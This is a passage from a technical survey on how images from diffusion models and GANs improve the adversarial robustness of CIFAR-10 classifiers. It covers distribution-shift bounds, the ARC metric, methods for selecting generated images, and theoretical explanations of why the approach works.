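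The proof uses the triangle inequality. Take a real frog x and its generated partner x̃, and let x′ be the nearest input to x that the classifier does not label "frog". Since x̃ is a frog too, x′ is also an error for x̃. The distance from x̃ to x′ is at most the distance from x̃ to x plus the distance from x to x′. The real frog's distance to its nearest error is therefore at least the generated frog's distance to its own nearest error, minus the distance between the two images. Averaging over the best pairing gives Rob(h, D) ≥ Rob(h, D̃) − cwd, and exchanging real and generated images gives the other half of the theorem. The pairing stays within each class because the argument needs partners with the same label.

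Suppose, in a one-dimensional example, that the generated frogs lie at −0.5, the generated ships lie at 0.5, and the classifier separates them at 0, so every generated image is 0.5 away from an error. If the real images in each class lie 0.1 away from the generated ones, cwd is 0.1, and the bound says average robustness on the real data cannot fall below 0.4. It is exactly 0.4 if the real classes lie at −0.4 and 0.4. If both real classes are instead shifted 0.1 to the right, to −0.4 and 0.6, the average is still 0.5. The theorem covers the worst case, and the actual loss depends on the direction of the generator's error.

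Sehwag and colleagues proved that no smaller limit holds for every classifier. They moved each image part of the way towards its nearest error, which lowers average robustness by exactly the average distance moved. A particular training method might still do much better than the bound, but they left finding one as an open question. They also tested the theorem on ten artificial Gaussian classes in 128 dimensions, where a formula gives a slightly larger version of the distance. The change in a trained network's average robustness stayed below the bound as they altered the means and covariances of the classes.

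Another theorem shows that the limit on the penalty shrinks to (1 − p) × cwd when a fraction p of the training distribution is real. In a pool of 50,000 real images and a million generated ones, p is under 5%, so the real images lower the limit by less than 5%. The 2021 recipe gives real images a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, which lowers the limit by 30% or 40%. But the theorem assumes fresh images from the real distribution, whereas training repeats the same 50,000. Giving them more weight therefore brings back some of the generalization penalty, which helps explain why the best share of real data usually lies between the extremes.

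### From average distance to robust accuracy

Theorem 1 limits an average distance to the nearest error, while the experiments measure robust accuracy, the share of images that survive an attack of 8/255 (8 brightness levels). Two classifiers can have the same average distance but different robust accuracy. If every image is 7 levels from its nearest error, the average is 7 levels and robust accuracy is zero. If half of the images are misclassified outright, which counts as a distance of zero, and the rest are 14 levels from an error, the average is also 7 levels but robust accuracy is 50%. A small change in the average can also accompany a large change in robust accuracy. If every image is 8.5 levels from an error on the generated data and 7.5 on the real data, the average falls by one level and robust accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

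The bound is also unlikely to give a useful number for photographs. Estimating cwd from samples is hard, and the nearest-neighbour distances that Sehwag and colleagues report are large. On average, a DDPM image is 9.34 away from the closest real image in pixel space. If that is an ℓ2 distance on the usual scale from 0 to 1, it is almost 19 times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. These distances overstate the gap between the distributions, because even two batches of real photographs are far apart in 3,072 dimensions. But a bound calculated from them would not rule out a complete loss of robustness. The theorem is more useful for describing what a good generator should achieve than for predicting how robust a given network will be.

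### ARC, a distance measured with perturbed images

A classifier's accuracy at telling generated images from real ones, the task a GAN's discriminator is trained on, is a poor measure of how close they are because the task is too easy. An ordinary ResNet-18 recognised DDPM images with 98.3% accuracy and images from six GANs with at least 99.6%, so the scores hardly separated good generators from bad ones. A tiny network with two convolutional layers singled out the DDPM, with 59.1% accuracy against more than 92% for every GAN, but it did not rank the GANs correctly.

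Sehwag and colleagues made the task harder by letting an attacker perturb both kinds of image. If tiny perturbations make them indistinguishable, the two distributions are close. For a discriminator σ that should answer 1 for real and 0 for generated, robust accuracy at budget ε is

$$\mathrm{Racc}_\varepsilon(\sigma)=\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\sigma(x')=1\ \forall x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim\tilde D}\big[\sigma(x')=0\ \forall x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)\big],$$

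where B_ε(x) contains every input within ε of x. Their metric, ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve of the best discriminator, Racc\*, and the 50% that guessing achieves:

$$\mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty\big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon-\tfrac12\big)\,d\varepsilon$$

(The paper's formula for Racc\* takes a minimum over discriminators, but the accompanying text describes the best discriminator, which implies a maximum.) A low ARC means accuracy drops to 50% at a small budget.

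In the one-dimensional example with real classes at ±0.4 and generated ones at ±0.5, the best discriminator has its boundaries at ±0.45. It is always right until the attacker's budget reaches 0.05, which is enough to move both real and generated images onto the boundaries. ARC is therefore 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the cwd of 0.1.

A second theorem generalises this by proving that cwd is at least four times ARC. If a real image and its generated partner are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can move both to the point halfway between them, where no discriminator can tell them apart. The discriminator can therefore beat guessing only on pairs more than 2ε apart. Adding up its advantage over all budgets gives ARC, which is at most a quarter of the average distance between partners.

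This theorem proves that cwd is large when ARC is large, but cwd can also be large when ARC is small, so a small ARC cannot rule out a large loss of robustness. The discriminator also ignores labels, so a generator that made perfect images but labelled half the frogs as ships would have an ARC of zero and still be a poor source of training data. The case for ARC therefore rests mainly on how well it predicts the outcome of training.

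### A test on seven generators

For that test, Sehwag and colleagues drew a million images each from the DDPM and six GANs, all trained on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each set without any real images and measured its robust accuracy on the real test set. To calculate ARC, they trained a separate ResNet-18 discriminator for each generator and each perturbation budget, and combined three runs. The table also gives the clean accuracy of classifiers trained on the same images without attacks.

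| Training images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 94.8% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 91.2% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 92.3% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 92.7% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 87.4% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 84.9% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 86.7% | 4.61 | 1.55 |
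| 50,000 real photographs | 48.7% | – | – | – |

The order by ARC matches the order by robust accuracy. FID ranks StyleGAN ahead of the DDPM, although robust accuracy was 8.1 points lower with StyleGAN images. It also ranks WGAN-ALP last, although it came third in robust accuracy. On average, FID misplaced a generator by 1.7 ranks. The Inception score, another common measure of image quality, did equally badly, and the distance to the nearest real image did slightly worse. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that FID failed because its feature network had been trained on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10, but recalculating it with a CIFAR-10 network did not help.

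Only the DDPM beat the real photographs. All six GANs did worse, even though each supplied twenty times as many images. The choice of generator also affected robustness about twice as much as ordinary accuracy. The best and worst generators differed by 20.7 points in robustness and 9.9 points in accuracy.

A perfect ranking of seven generators would rarely happen by chance, since there are 5,040 possible orders. But the last three are within 1.3 points of each other, and training again might have changed their order. Only one of the seven is a diffusion model, so the test cannot show whether ARC would distinguish between diffusion models. Within a single diffusion family, FID was a better guide than it is here. A 99%-accurate classifier labelled the images from the DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN, while the other four generators supplied their own labels. Wrong labels, which ARC would not detect,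 may partly explain the poor results of the last three. ARC is also less exact for ordinary training, where WGAN-ALP and E2GAN gave higher accuracy than StyleGAN.

### Complementarity and coverage

Gowal and colleagues examined the same problem by looking at where the generated images fall among the real ones. They used features from the Inception network to repeat the nearest-neighbour comparison from the DeepMind team's March paper, and derived two measures from that comparison.

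Complementarity describes how these neighbours are split between training images, test images and other generated images. For a perfect generator, each group would make up about a third. Coverage is the number of different photographs that appear as a nearest neighbour, as a share of the 10,000 taken from each set. If a generator makes the same few frogs over and over, coverage is low because their nearest neighbours are the same few photographs.

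The table compares four generators with mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and with samples from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the photographs of each class. The Gaussian samples are extremely blurry. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on photographs and a million images of one kind, mixed in the best proportion for that kind. Without generated images, the network reaches 54.44%.

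| Images | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour among its own kind | Coverage of test set | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 45.61% | 7.71 | – |
| Gaussian | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
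| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The DDPM comes closest to equal thirds, and its coverage of the test set is close to the 52.27% that the real training photographs achieve. Mixup images stay too near their originals. BigGAN and VDVAE images mostly have each other as neighbours, so they are either too alike or too far from real photographs. Features from a different network led to the same conclusions.

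These measures identify the weak generators well but are little help in comparing the best two, StyleGAN2 and the DDPM. Gowal and colleagues read the StyleGAN2 figures as a sign of slight memorisation, because more of its neighbours came from the training set than from the test set, but the difference is only 91 images out of 10,000 and could be chance. Coverage differs by less than one point between the two generators, yet robust accuracy differs by 2.56 points. ARC did better on this pair, at least for the version of StyleGAN that Sehwag and colleagues used, giving it a value five times the DDPM's.

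The clearest evidence that BigGAN's problem is distribution shift comes from testing classifiers on new generated images as well as on photographs. The WRN-28-10 trained on BigGAN images alone was about 95% robust on new BigGAN images, but 51.61 points worse on real photographs. For the DDPM, the gap was 5.74 points, from about 64% to 58.43%. Gowal and colleagues describe the BigGAN result as overfitting to the generated samples, but in the terms of the Princeton theory it is a distribution-shift penalty, because the network generalised very well to new images from the same generator. BigGAN's images were easier to classify robustly than real ones, probably because they vary too little.

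Part of this gap may arise because the team kept only the BigGAN images that a classifier recognised most confidently, but did not filter the DDPM images this way. Such a filter favours easy, typical images. It also worsened BigGAN's FID, from 11.07 for the generator to 13.78 for the selected set.

### Why did StyleGAN images help in one study and not in the other?

Both groups found that diffusion images were better than GAN images, but their results differed on whether StyleGAN images help at all. When Sehwag and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 on photographs and StyleGAN images, its robust accuracy was 52.5%, slightly below their baseline of 53.1%. Gowal and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 3.73 points. Generator quality is unlikely to explain the difference, since the FID scores were similar, at 2.92 and 2.57.

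The most likely reason is the share of real data. Sehwag and colleagues chose their share of 0.4 using DDPM images. Gowal and colleagues tuned the share for each generator and found that the best value differed. When the generator is worse, more real images are needed to keep training close to the real distribution. Gaussian samples, an extreme case, raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real, but lowered it when less than half was real. A share of 0.4 could easily be too low for StyleGAN images.

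The baselines also differ. Princeton's 53.1% is the 2019 TRADES result, so the 0.6-point drop combines the effects of StyleGAN images and a different training method. DeepMind's 3.73-point gain is more trustworthy. Princeton reports no StyleGAN runs with a higher share of real data, which would have been the direct test.

The advantage of diffusion models also depends on the dataset. On CelebA, Sehwag and colleagues obtained 63.1% robust accuracy with images from StyleFormer, a GAN, and 63.4% with DDPM images. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they obtained 28.2% with BigGAN and 28.4% with the DDPM, against 28.1% without generated images. Of these three datasets, only CIFAR-10 shows a large gap between GANs and diffusion models, and even there a well-chosen share of real data makes the gap much smaller.

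### Choosing individual images

Even a good generator makes some bad images, and training on every image it makes takes a lot of compute. According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), adversarial training requires millions of generated images even for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. Several groups have therefore tried to select the most useful images.

Sehwag and colleagues reused their robust discriminator to score generated images. An image's synthetic score is the lowest probability of being generated that the discriminator gives it under attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.25/255. A low score means that a tiny change is enough to make the image pass as real. They sorted six million DDPM images by this score into ten equal groups and, for each group, trained a ResNet-18 on the photographs plus that group's images. Groups with lower scores produced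 more robust networks, with a difference of up to four points between the lowest- and highest-scoring groups.

The practical gain was much smaller. Compared with choosing images at random, the selection method used for the main results raised robust accuracy by an average of 0.2 points under the ℓ∞ norm and about 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm. It discarded only the worst third of the images, and most DDPM images are already fairly good. A separate filter for doubtful labels, which removed images when two classifiers disagreed and neither was at least 90% confident, added 0.1 points.

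Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, questioned whether generated images should resemble real ones as closely as possible. They took the two Gaussian classes of Schmidt and colleagues, centred on μ and −μ, and let the generator centre its classes on cμ and −cμ, so that a faithful generator has c = 1. They proved that the number of generated samples sufficient for a robust error of at most 0.1% is proportional to 1/c, so fewer samples suffice when the generator exaggerates the difference between the classes. In a 100-dimensional simulation, ten generated points with c = 1.5 gave 76.0% robust accuracy, compared with 65.6% for c = 1 and 68.4% for ten real points. With a hundred points the advantage over c = 1 shrank to one percentage point, and in two dimensions it mostly disappeared or reversed.

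This is consistent with Theorem 1, even though cwd grows as c rises above 1, because the theorem limits how much one fixed classifier's performance can differ between two distributions. A more distant proxy can still produce a better classifier if it lowers the generalization penalty by more than it raises the penalty from distribution shift. When the classes are further apart, each sample has more signal relative to its noise, and fewer pseudo-labels are wrong.

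To apply the idea to images, Ouyang and colleagues added the gradient of a contrastive loss to every denoising step of a trained diffusion model. The loss pushes the images in a batch apart in a classifier's feature space. They tested this guidance in six comparisons on CIFAR-10, using between 50,000 and a million generated images and both the standard sampler and a faster one. It changed robust accuracy by between −0.12 and +0.71 points. Five of the six changes were positive, but several were no larger than the variation between runs.

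The same team also compared four rules for selecting images after generation, and the choice of rule mattered more when the set was small. With 50,000 generated images, robust accuracy ranged from about 49.5% to 55.2%. With a million, all four results lay between 56.1% and 57.2%. For the small set, the best rule kept the images with the largest gradients under the adversarial loss, while one of the weakest kept those with the largest gradients under the ordinary loss, so an image that helps a network learn to classify does not necessarily help much with robustness.

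Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, found the same on real photographs. They scored each training image by how much the network's confidence in its correct label fluctuated during training, and discarded half the images. Scores from ordinary and adversarial training led to opposite decisions for a third of the photographs.

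Such scores normally require training on every image, which selection is meant to avoid when there are millions. Nieth and colleagues therefore calculated them for a small set, including 100,000 generated images, and estimated the score of any other image from its nearest neighbours in feature space. They used these estimates to reduce two million generated images to one million. Training on the chosen million gave 63.56% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm, against 63.13% for a random million. Under the ℓ2 norm, selection with a related score gave 81.38%, against 80.79% for random selection. When the classes were not kept balanced, selection under the ℓ∞ norm gave 62.29%, worse than choosing at random.

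Most of these methods are meant to improve robust accuracy, but the largest reported gain from selection is in clean accuracy. *PUMA* (Maroto and Frossard, 2024) ranked images by margin, their distance from the classifier's decision boundary. Earlier work on small datasets had recommended discarding the images with the lowest margins, which are the hardest. With a million EDM images, this no longer improved robustness and lowered clean accuracy from 87.87% to 86.05%. Discarding the easiest 22% instead raised clean accuracy to 88.87% but lowered robust accuracy from 58.57% to 57.40%.

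Maroto and Frossard explain this with a simple linear model. If an image lies closer to the true boundary between two classes than the perturbation budget, the training attack can push it across, making its label wrong. When the easy images are removed, these mislabelled ones make up a larger part of the training set. Their method therefore discards the easiest images and weakens the training attack on those nearest the boundary. On a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose to 91.37% while robust accuracy stayed at 58.53%. They measured robustness with a single older attack, Carlini–Wagner, rather than AutoAttack, so the claim that robustness did not suffer needs a stronger test. The method also requires an already trained robust network to estimate each image's distance from the boundary.

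Lack of variety made GAN images a poor source of robustness, and Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, found that modern generators still produce too many typical images of each class and too few unusual ones. They divide the real photographs of a class into those that are the nearest neighbour of some other photograph and those that are not, and select generated images to match both groups. They give an image a higher score for resembling a real photograph and for departing from the typical look of its class. With this selection, classifiers matched the accuracy of training on real data with up to 40% fewer generated images. They tested ordinary classification and segmentation rather than resistance to adversarial attack, where a closer match to the unusual photographs might matter even more.

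## How can a generator help when it has seen no new images?

When a generator is trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, its images depend only on those photographs and random numbers. Even a million of them therefore contain no more information about real frogs and ships than the training set does. Web photographs do add information, because each one is a new observation. Yet Sehwag and colleagues reached slightly higher robust accuracy by adding generated images than Carmon and colleagues had by adding half a million web photographs.

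The result also suggests that a lack of data is not the only limit on adversarial training. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in their two-class model, no learning algorithm can produce a robust classifier from too few examples. That includes training a generator and then training a classifier on its images. Since this procedure improves robustness on CIFAR-10, the 50,000 training photographs must contain more usable information than ordinary adversarial training extracts.

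There are two main explanations. A generator may have correct assumptions about images built into it, which reach the classifier through the samples. Or the extra images may act as regularization, keeping the classifier from fitting its training set too closely.

### Blurry samples from a Gaussian

This question is hardest to answer for the crudest generator that Gowal and colleagues tried. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find the 200 patterns along which the 5,000 training images vary most. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the strengths of these patterns in the images. A generated frog is the average frog plus a random mixture of the 200 frog patterns, with brightness values clipped to the valid range. The results are blurs of colour that are easy to tell apart from photographs.

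They drew 100,000 such images per class and mixed them with the real photographs in different proportions. Every mix with 50% to 90% real data improved the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10, and the largest gain was 0.93 points, at 80%. Mixes with less than 50% real data reduced it.

Gowal and colleagues compare the gain to that from weight averaging or TRADES. The gain is about 2.4 times the standard deviation between training runs, though choosing the best of several shares probably inflates it a little. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because all shares from 50% to 90% gave an improvement. The Gaussian keeps only a small part of the information in the photographs, but its samples still helped a network that was also trained on those photographs.

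### Four conditions for generated data to be enough

To explain this, Gowal and colleagues asked when a classifier trained only on generated images could match one trained on unlimited real images. They found four conditions. Some matter for networks of limited capacity, which can represent only some functions, and others matter for networks of unlimited capacity.

| Condition | Requirement | Limited capacity | Unlimited capacity |
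|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labeller | The classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels is right on every realistic image | assumed | assumed |
| Matching distribution | The generator produces every kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality | assumed | – |
| No accidental adversarial examples | The generator never produces an image that lies within ε of a realistic one but gets a different label from the labeller | – | assumed |
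| Sufficient coverage | The generator has some chance, however small, of producing an image from any region of realistic images | – | assumed |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network may still do well when they fail. The proof for limited capacity is that if the labels are right and the distributions match, training on generated images is the same optimisation problem as training on real images, so it has the same solution. When the match is only approximate, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions limits the loss of robustness.

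If the classifier has unlimited capacity, it isn't harmed when the generator produces realistic images too rarely or adds any number of unrealistic ones. Because no two nearby images have conflicting labels, a sufficiently flexible network can classify every generated image correctly under every allowed perturbation. The generated images reach every region of realistic images, so the network must also classify images in those regions correctly. A smaller network can't fit every image equally well, and it may lose accuracy on photographs in order to fit blurry images.

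The condition on accidental adversarial examples is probably easy to meet. Adversarial examples are rare enough that even strong attacks without access to gradients need thousands of attempts to find one, so a generator is unlikely to produce them by chance.

The argument is weaker on coverage. A Gaussian over all 3,072 colour values would have a non-zero chance of producing something close to any photograph. But the samples in the experiment combine only 200 patterns per class, which limits them to a small part of that space, so strictly they fail the condition. Even a million samples from a full Gaussian would almost certainly include none within 8/255 of a given photograph. The theory therefore shows that a crude generator need not prevent robustness when samples, computation and capacity are unlimited, but it doesn't predict that a million blurry images will help a WRN-28-10.

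### Tests that break the conditions

Gowal and colleagues then tested these conditions by violating them. To test the labeller condition, they trained classifiers of different accuracy, used each to label a million DDPM images, and measured the resulting robust accuracy on real test photographs. The table compares their weakest labeller with the usual one.

| Network | No generated images | Labeller with 74.47% accuracy | Labeller with 95.68% accuracy |
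|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 58.15% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 59.83% | 63.58% |

The weak labeller misclassifies about a quarter of test photographs, but its labels still preserved 59% of the gain for the smaller network and 42% for the larger one. One likely reason is that the second term of the TRADES loss does not use labels. The larger network may have lost more because it has more capacity to learn the wrong labels, although two networks are too few to establish this.

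Testing the other conditions requires knowing the true distribution, and nobody knows it for photographs. The team therefore treated the distribution of BigGAN images as the true one. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN images and Gaussian blurs and tested them on 10,000 new BigGAN images. As the share of BigGAN images rose, the training distribution approached the BigGAN distribution, and robust error fell close to zero for networks of every size.

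The test of coverage kept 99% of the training images as blurs and drew the remaining 1% from BigGAN, using between zero and ten of its classes. Adding classes helped the larger networks much more than the smaller ones. With all ten, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than the ResNet-18. This fits the theory, since a large network can learn from the few realistic images while still fitting the blurs. However, the test is easier than the real problem because BigGAN images vary little and are easy to classify robustly.

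Capacity has a much weaker effect on photographs. With 100 million DDPM images, robust accuracy rose by 7.86 points for the ResNet-18, 8.94 for the WRN-28-10 and 8.96 for the WRN-70-16. The two WideResNets gained almost the same amount, although the larger has more than seven times as many parameters. The DDPM's distribution may already be close enough to the real one for capacity to matter little, as in the test with a high share of BigGAN images.

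Generated images may be more useful for robustness if their distribution differs from that of the real data. Ouyang and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes centred on μ and −μ, under an attack that can shift every feature by up to ε. With many generated samples, robust error is lowest when the generated classes are centred on multiples of μ − ε𝟏, where 𝟏 is a vector of ones. If μ is (1, 0.2) and ε is 0.2, the best generator centres its classes on multiples of (0.8, 0), leaving out the second feature because the attacker can cancel it. For clean accuracy, the best direction is still μ. A generator could therefore help by using information about the attack, which the real photographs do not contain. An ordinary DDPM is trained without that information, so this cannot explain its success.

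### Label cost and generator cost

Any explanation must also account for why extra data help robust training much more than ordinary training. When Carmon and colleagues added half a million web photographs, robust accuracy rose by about six points, but ordinary training gained almost nothing in clean accuracy. In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) object that earlier theories, including those by Carmon, Zhai, Sehwag and their colleagues, cannot explain this difference. Those theories give upper limits on the robust error. Extra data lower the limits, which shows that the data may help robust training but doesn't explain why they help ordinary training so little.

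Xing and colleagues instead calculated the error itself, up to terms that become negligible as the number of real examples grows. They did so for linear and logistic regression, where a model is just a list of weights. Their procedure follows the 2021 recipe. An ordinary model with weights θ̂₀, trained on n₁ real examples, labels n₂ generated ones, and adversarial training on both sets gives the robust model θ̃. If θ₀ denotes the true clean weights and θ_ε the best possible robust weights, then

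$$\theta_\varepsilon-\tilde\theta\;\approx\;\underbrace{\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,H^{-1}M\,(\hat\theta_0-\theta_0)}_{\text{error from the labels}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{H^{-1}}{n_1+n_2}\sum_{\text{all examples}}\nabla\ell_\varepsilon(x,y,\theta_\varepsilon)}_{\text{error from the inputs}}$$

Here ∇ℓ_ε is the gradient of the adversarial loss, and y is the label a perfect labeller would give. H measures how much this gradient changes with the robust model's weights, and M measures how much it changes with the labeller's weights. The excess risk, meaning the adversarial loss above the lowest achievable value, depends on the squared size of the two errors. It has a label term due to the labels, a generator term due to the inputs, and a third term due to their interaction.

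The generator adds little error when the generated images resemble real ones. At the best robust weights, the gradient averages to zero over the real distribution. With a perfect generator, the sum of the gradients over the n₂ generated images is therefore only noise, which averages out as n₂ grows. If the generator is imperfect, the average gradient is not zero, and some error remains however many images it produces.

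The label cost explains the difference from ordinary training. Without an attack, the squared error depends only on the difference between the new model's weights and the labeller's, so the two sets of weights have equal and opposite effects and M = −H. With unlimited generated data, the new model then copies the labeller, including its mistakes. (Other methods, which update the pseudo-labels during training, can still improve ordinary models.) An attack breaks this symmetry because it exploits the new model's weights, not the labeller's. The loss becomes more sensitive to the new model's weights than to the labeller's, so the labeller's errors matter less.

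By contrast, adversarial training on the real examples alone becomes much less accurate as the attack strengthens. In a linear simulation by Xing and colleagues, the excess risk from the labels therefore shrank relative to the excess risk of training on real examples alone. With a perfect generator, almost all the remaining excess risk comes from the labels, so the advantage of extra data grows as the attack strengthens.

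### A worked linear example

A linear model with two features shows why a robust learner needs to know the distribution of the inputs. The target is Y = θ₀ᵀX plus noise with variance σ², and the features are independent Gaussian variables with variances v₁ and v₂. An attacker who can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of ε can increase the size of any prediction error by ε‖θ‖. Xing (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, uses the resulting formula for the average squared error under attack, which can be written as

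$$s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|\,s+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2,\qquad s^2=\sum_j v_j(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2+\sigma^2$$

Without an attack, only s² remains, and it is smallest at θ = θ₀ whatever the variances are. An attack makes large weights harmful because they let the attacker change the prediction more. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best robust weights as (I + λΣ⁻¹)⁻¹θ₀, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and λ grows with the strength of the attack. For independent features, this multiplies each weight in θ₀ by v/(v + λ), where v is that feature's variance.

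With λ = 0.5 and feature variances of 4 and 0.25, the first weight shrinks to 4/4.5 = 0.889 of its clean value and the second to 0.25/0.75 = 0.333. Shrinking either weight limits how much an attacker can change the prediction through that feature, but shrinking the second reduces accuracy less because the second feature varies little and so contributes little to the prediction.

If both true weights are 1 and the noise variance is 1, this λ corresponds to an attack of about ε = 0.48. The robust weights then lower the average squared error under attack from 2.55 to 2.16, but raise it on clean inputs from 1.00 to 1.16.

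The right amount of shrinkage depends on the features' variances, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. If the second feature also had a variance of 4, the same λ would give it a weight of 0.889 instead of 0.333. Its best clean weight would still be 1, because the best clean weights don't depend on the variances.

Shrinkage also reduces the effect of the labeller's mistakes on the robust model. If the labeller gives the second feature a weight of 1.3 instead of 1, the robust model's weight becomes 0.433 instead of 0.333 for the same λ. The error shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, so the squared error falls to a ninth of its original value.

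Xing and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the dependence on the input distribution in this model. The worst-case excess risk of any method is at least a constant times the larger of two quantities. The first is the unavoidable error in estimating θ₀, and the second is the unavoidable error in estimating Σ, multiplied by ε² and another constant. More unlabelled inputs reduce the second quantity, which is zero when there is no attack.

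### Where a generator's advantage could come from

The argument so far explains why new inputs, such as web photographs, help. A generator that only calculated Σ from the original training inputs would estimate it no better than those inputs allow. Theorem 1 of Xing and colleagues also assumes that the generator is independent of the training set, and the DDPM is not. They therefore gave a separate treatment of generators trained on the same data.

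In their example, the features are arranged in a line, like pixels in a row, and distant features are only weakly correlated. A feature's total covariance with all features more than k places away falls at least as fast as k^(−β), for some β > 0. An estimate that ignores this structure has a squared error of about d/n₁, where d is the number of features, while one that uses it has a squared error of about n₁^(−2β/(2β+1)). With β = 1, a thousand examples and a hundred features, these errors are about 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. A generator based on the better estimate produces better inputs, even though it is fitted to the same examples. Ordinary adversarial training has no obvious way to use such an assumption about the inputs.

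Image generators also have built-in assumptions of this kind. A DDPM's network consists largely of convolutional layers, which process neighbouring pixels together and apply the same operation across the image. But a WideResNet is convolutional too, so locality can't explain the generator's whole advantage. The generator must either have a built-in assumption that the classifier lacks or learn something from the photographs that the classifier's training objective doesn't require.

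Blurry Gaussian samples can help because a small number of them lowers the variance more than it raises the bias. Xing and colleagues split the error into variance, which comes from having few examples, and squared bias, which comes from the generator's inaccuracy. If n₂ is a tenth of n₁, the variance falls by about 9%, while the squared bias has a weight of only 0.8%. With very many poor samples, the bias outweighs the variance.

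The same calculation applies when the two sets have different weights. If real data gets 80% of the weight and the generated set is very large, the variance falls to about 0.8² = 64% of its former value, and the squared bias gets a weight of 0.2² = 4%. If real data gets 20%, the variance falls to about 4% and the squared bias gets a weight of 64%. This matches the pattern in the Gaussian experiment, where samples helped at high shares of real data and hurt at low ones, though a formula for simple models cannot predict the share at which samples start to help a deep network. Xing and colleagues also proved that with the optimal weight, a larger generated set always helps, even if the generator is poor.

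They tested these ideas on CIFAR-10 with a classifier for aeroplanes and cars, using 500 labelled photographs of each and a larger set of unlabelled photographs in place of generated images. Half of the unlabelled photographs showed aeroplanes and cars, to represent a perfect generator, and half showed other classes, to represent a poor one. With 4,000 unlabelled photographs, robust accuracy was 81.70% when all images counted equally and 84.29% with the best fixed weight. With 18,000, the figures were 86.22% and 87.54%. An algorithm that adjusted the weight early in training, based on the difference in adversarial loss between the two sets, did about as well as the best fixed weight.

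In a related test, photographs with pseudo-labels improved robustness as much as the same number with true labels, so the pseudo-labels did little harm. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of harm. However, the photographs were all real and new to the labeller, so the test cannot show how a generator helps without new observations.

### From large samples to two-layer networks

The 2022 theory assumes many more examples than features, which is unrealistic for images. In 2023, Xing let the numbers of examples and features grow together and trained the robust model only on generated inputs with pseudo-labels. When there were many features per labelled example, this worked better than adversarial training on the labelled examples. The generated inputs came from the exact true distribution, so the improvement again shows the value of a perfect generator.

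This version also qualifies the condition that the labeller be accurate, because a labeller tuned for clean predictions did not give the best robust model under a strong attack. Xing trained the labeller by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, and looked for the penalty that gave the best robust model. In a simulation with 50 labelled examples and 200 features, the best penalty was close to zero without an attack, about 1 at ε = 0.3 and about 3 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.7, tuning the penalty for clean predictions gave an adversarial risk of 1.114, compared with 1.019 for the best penalty. Gowal and colleagues found that more accurate labellers always helped on CIFAR-10, but their labellers passed on only a class for each image. In regression, the labeller also passes on the size of its predictions, and large predictions raise the adversarial risk under a strong attack.

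*Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extended the analysis to two-layer neural networks. The labeller trains on about as many examples as features, and the robust network then trains on far more generated examples than features. Xing tracked how the attack changes during training and found that such a network predicts about as well as a linear model with a particular ℓ2 penalty on its weights. This result holds for moderate attacks, whereas most earlier theory of this kind covered only attacks that become vanishingly small. It suggests that the shrinkage in the linear example is not peculiar to linear models, though a two-layer regression network is much simpler than a WRN-70-16 trained on photographs.

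### Extra information or regularization?

A simpler explanation is that generated images reduce robust overfitting. A network that trains on the same 50,000 images hundreds of times starts to fit their peculiarities, and a million extra images make this harder. CutMix has a similar effect without a generator. Combined with weight averaging, it improved a WRN-70-16 almost half as much as DDPM images did. The two gains also partly overlapped, as expected if both methods partly solve the same problem.

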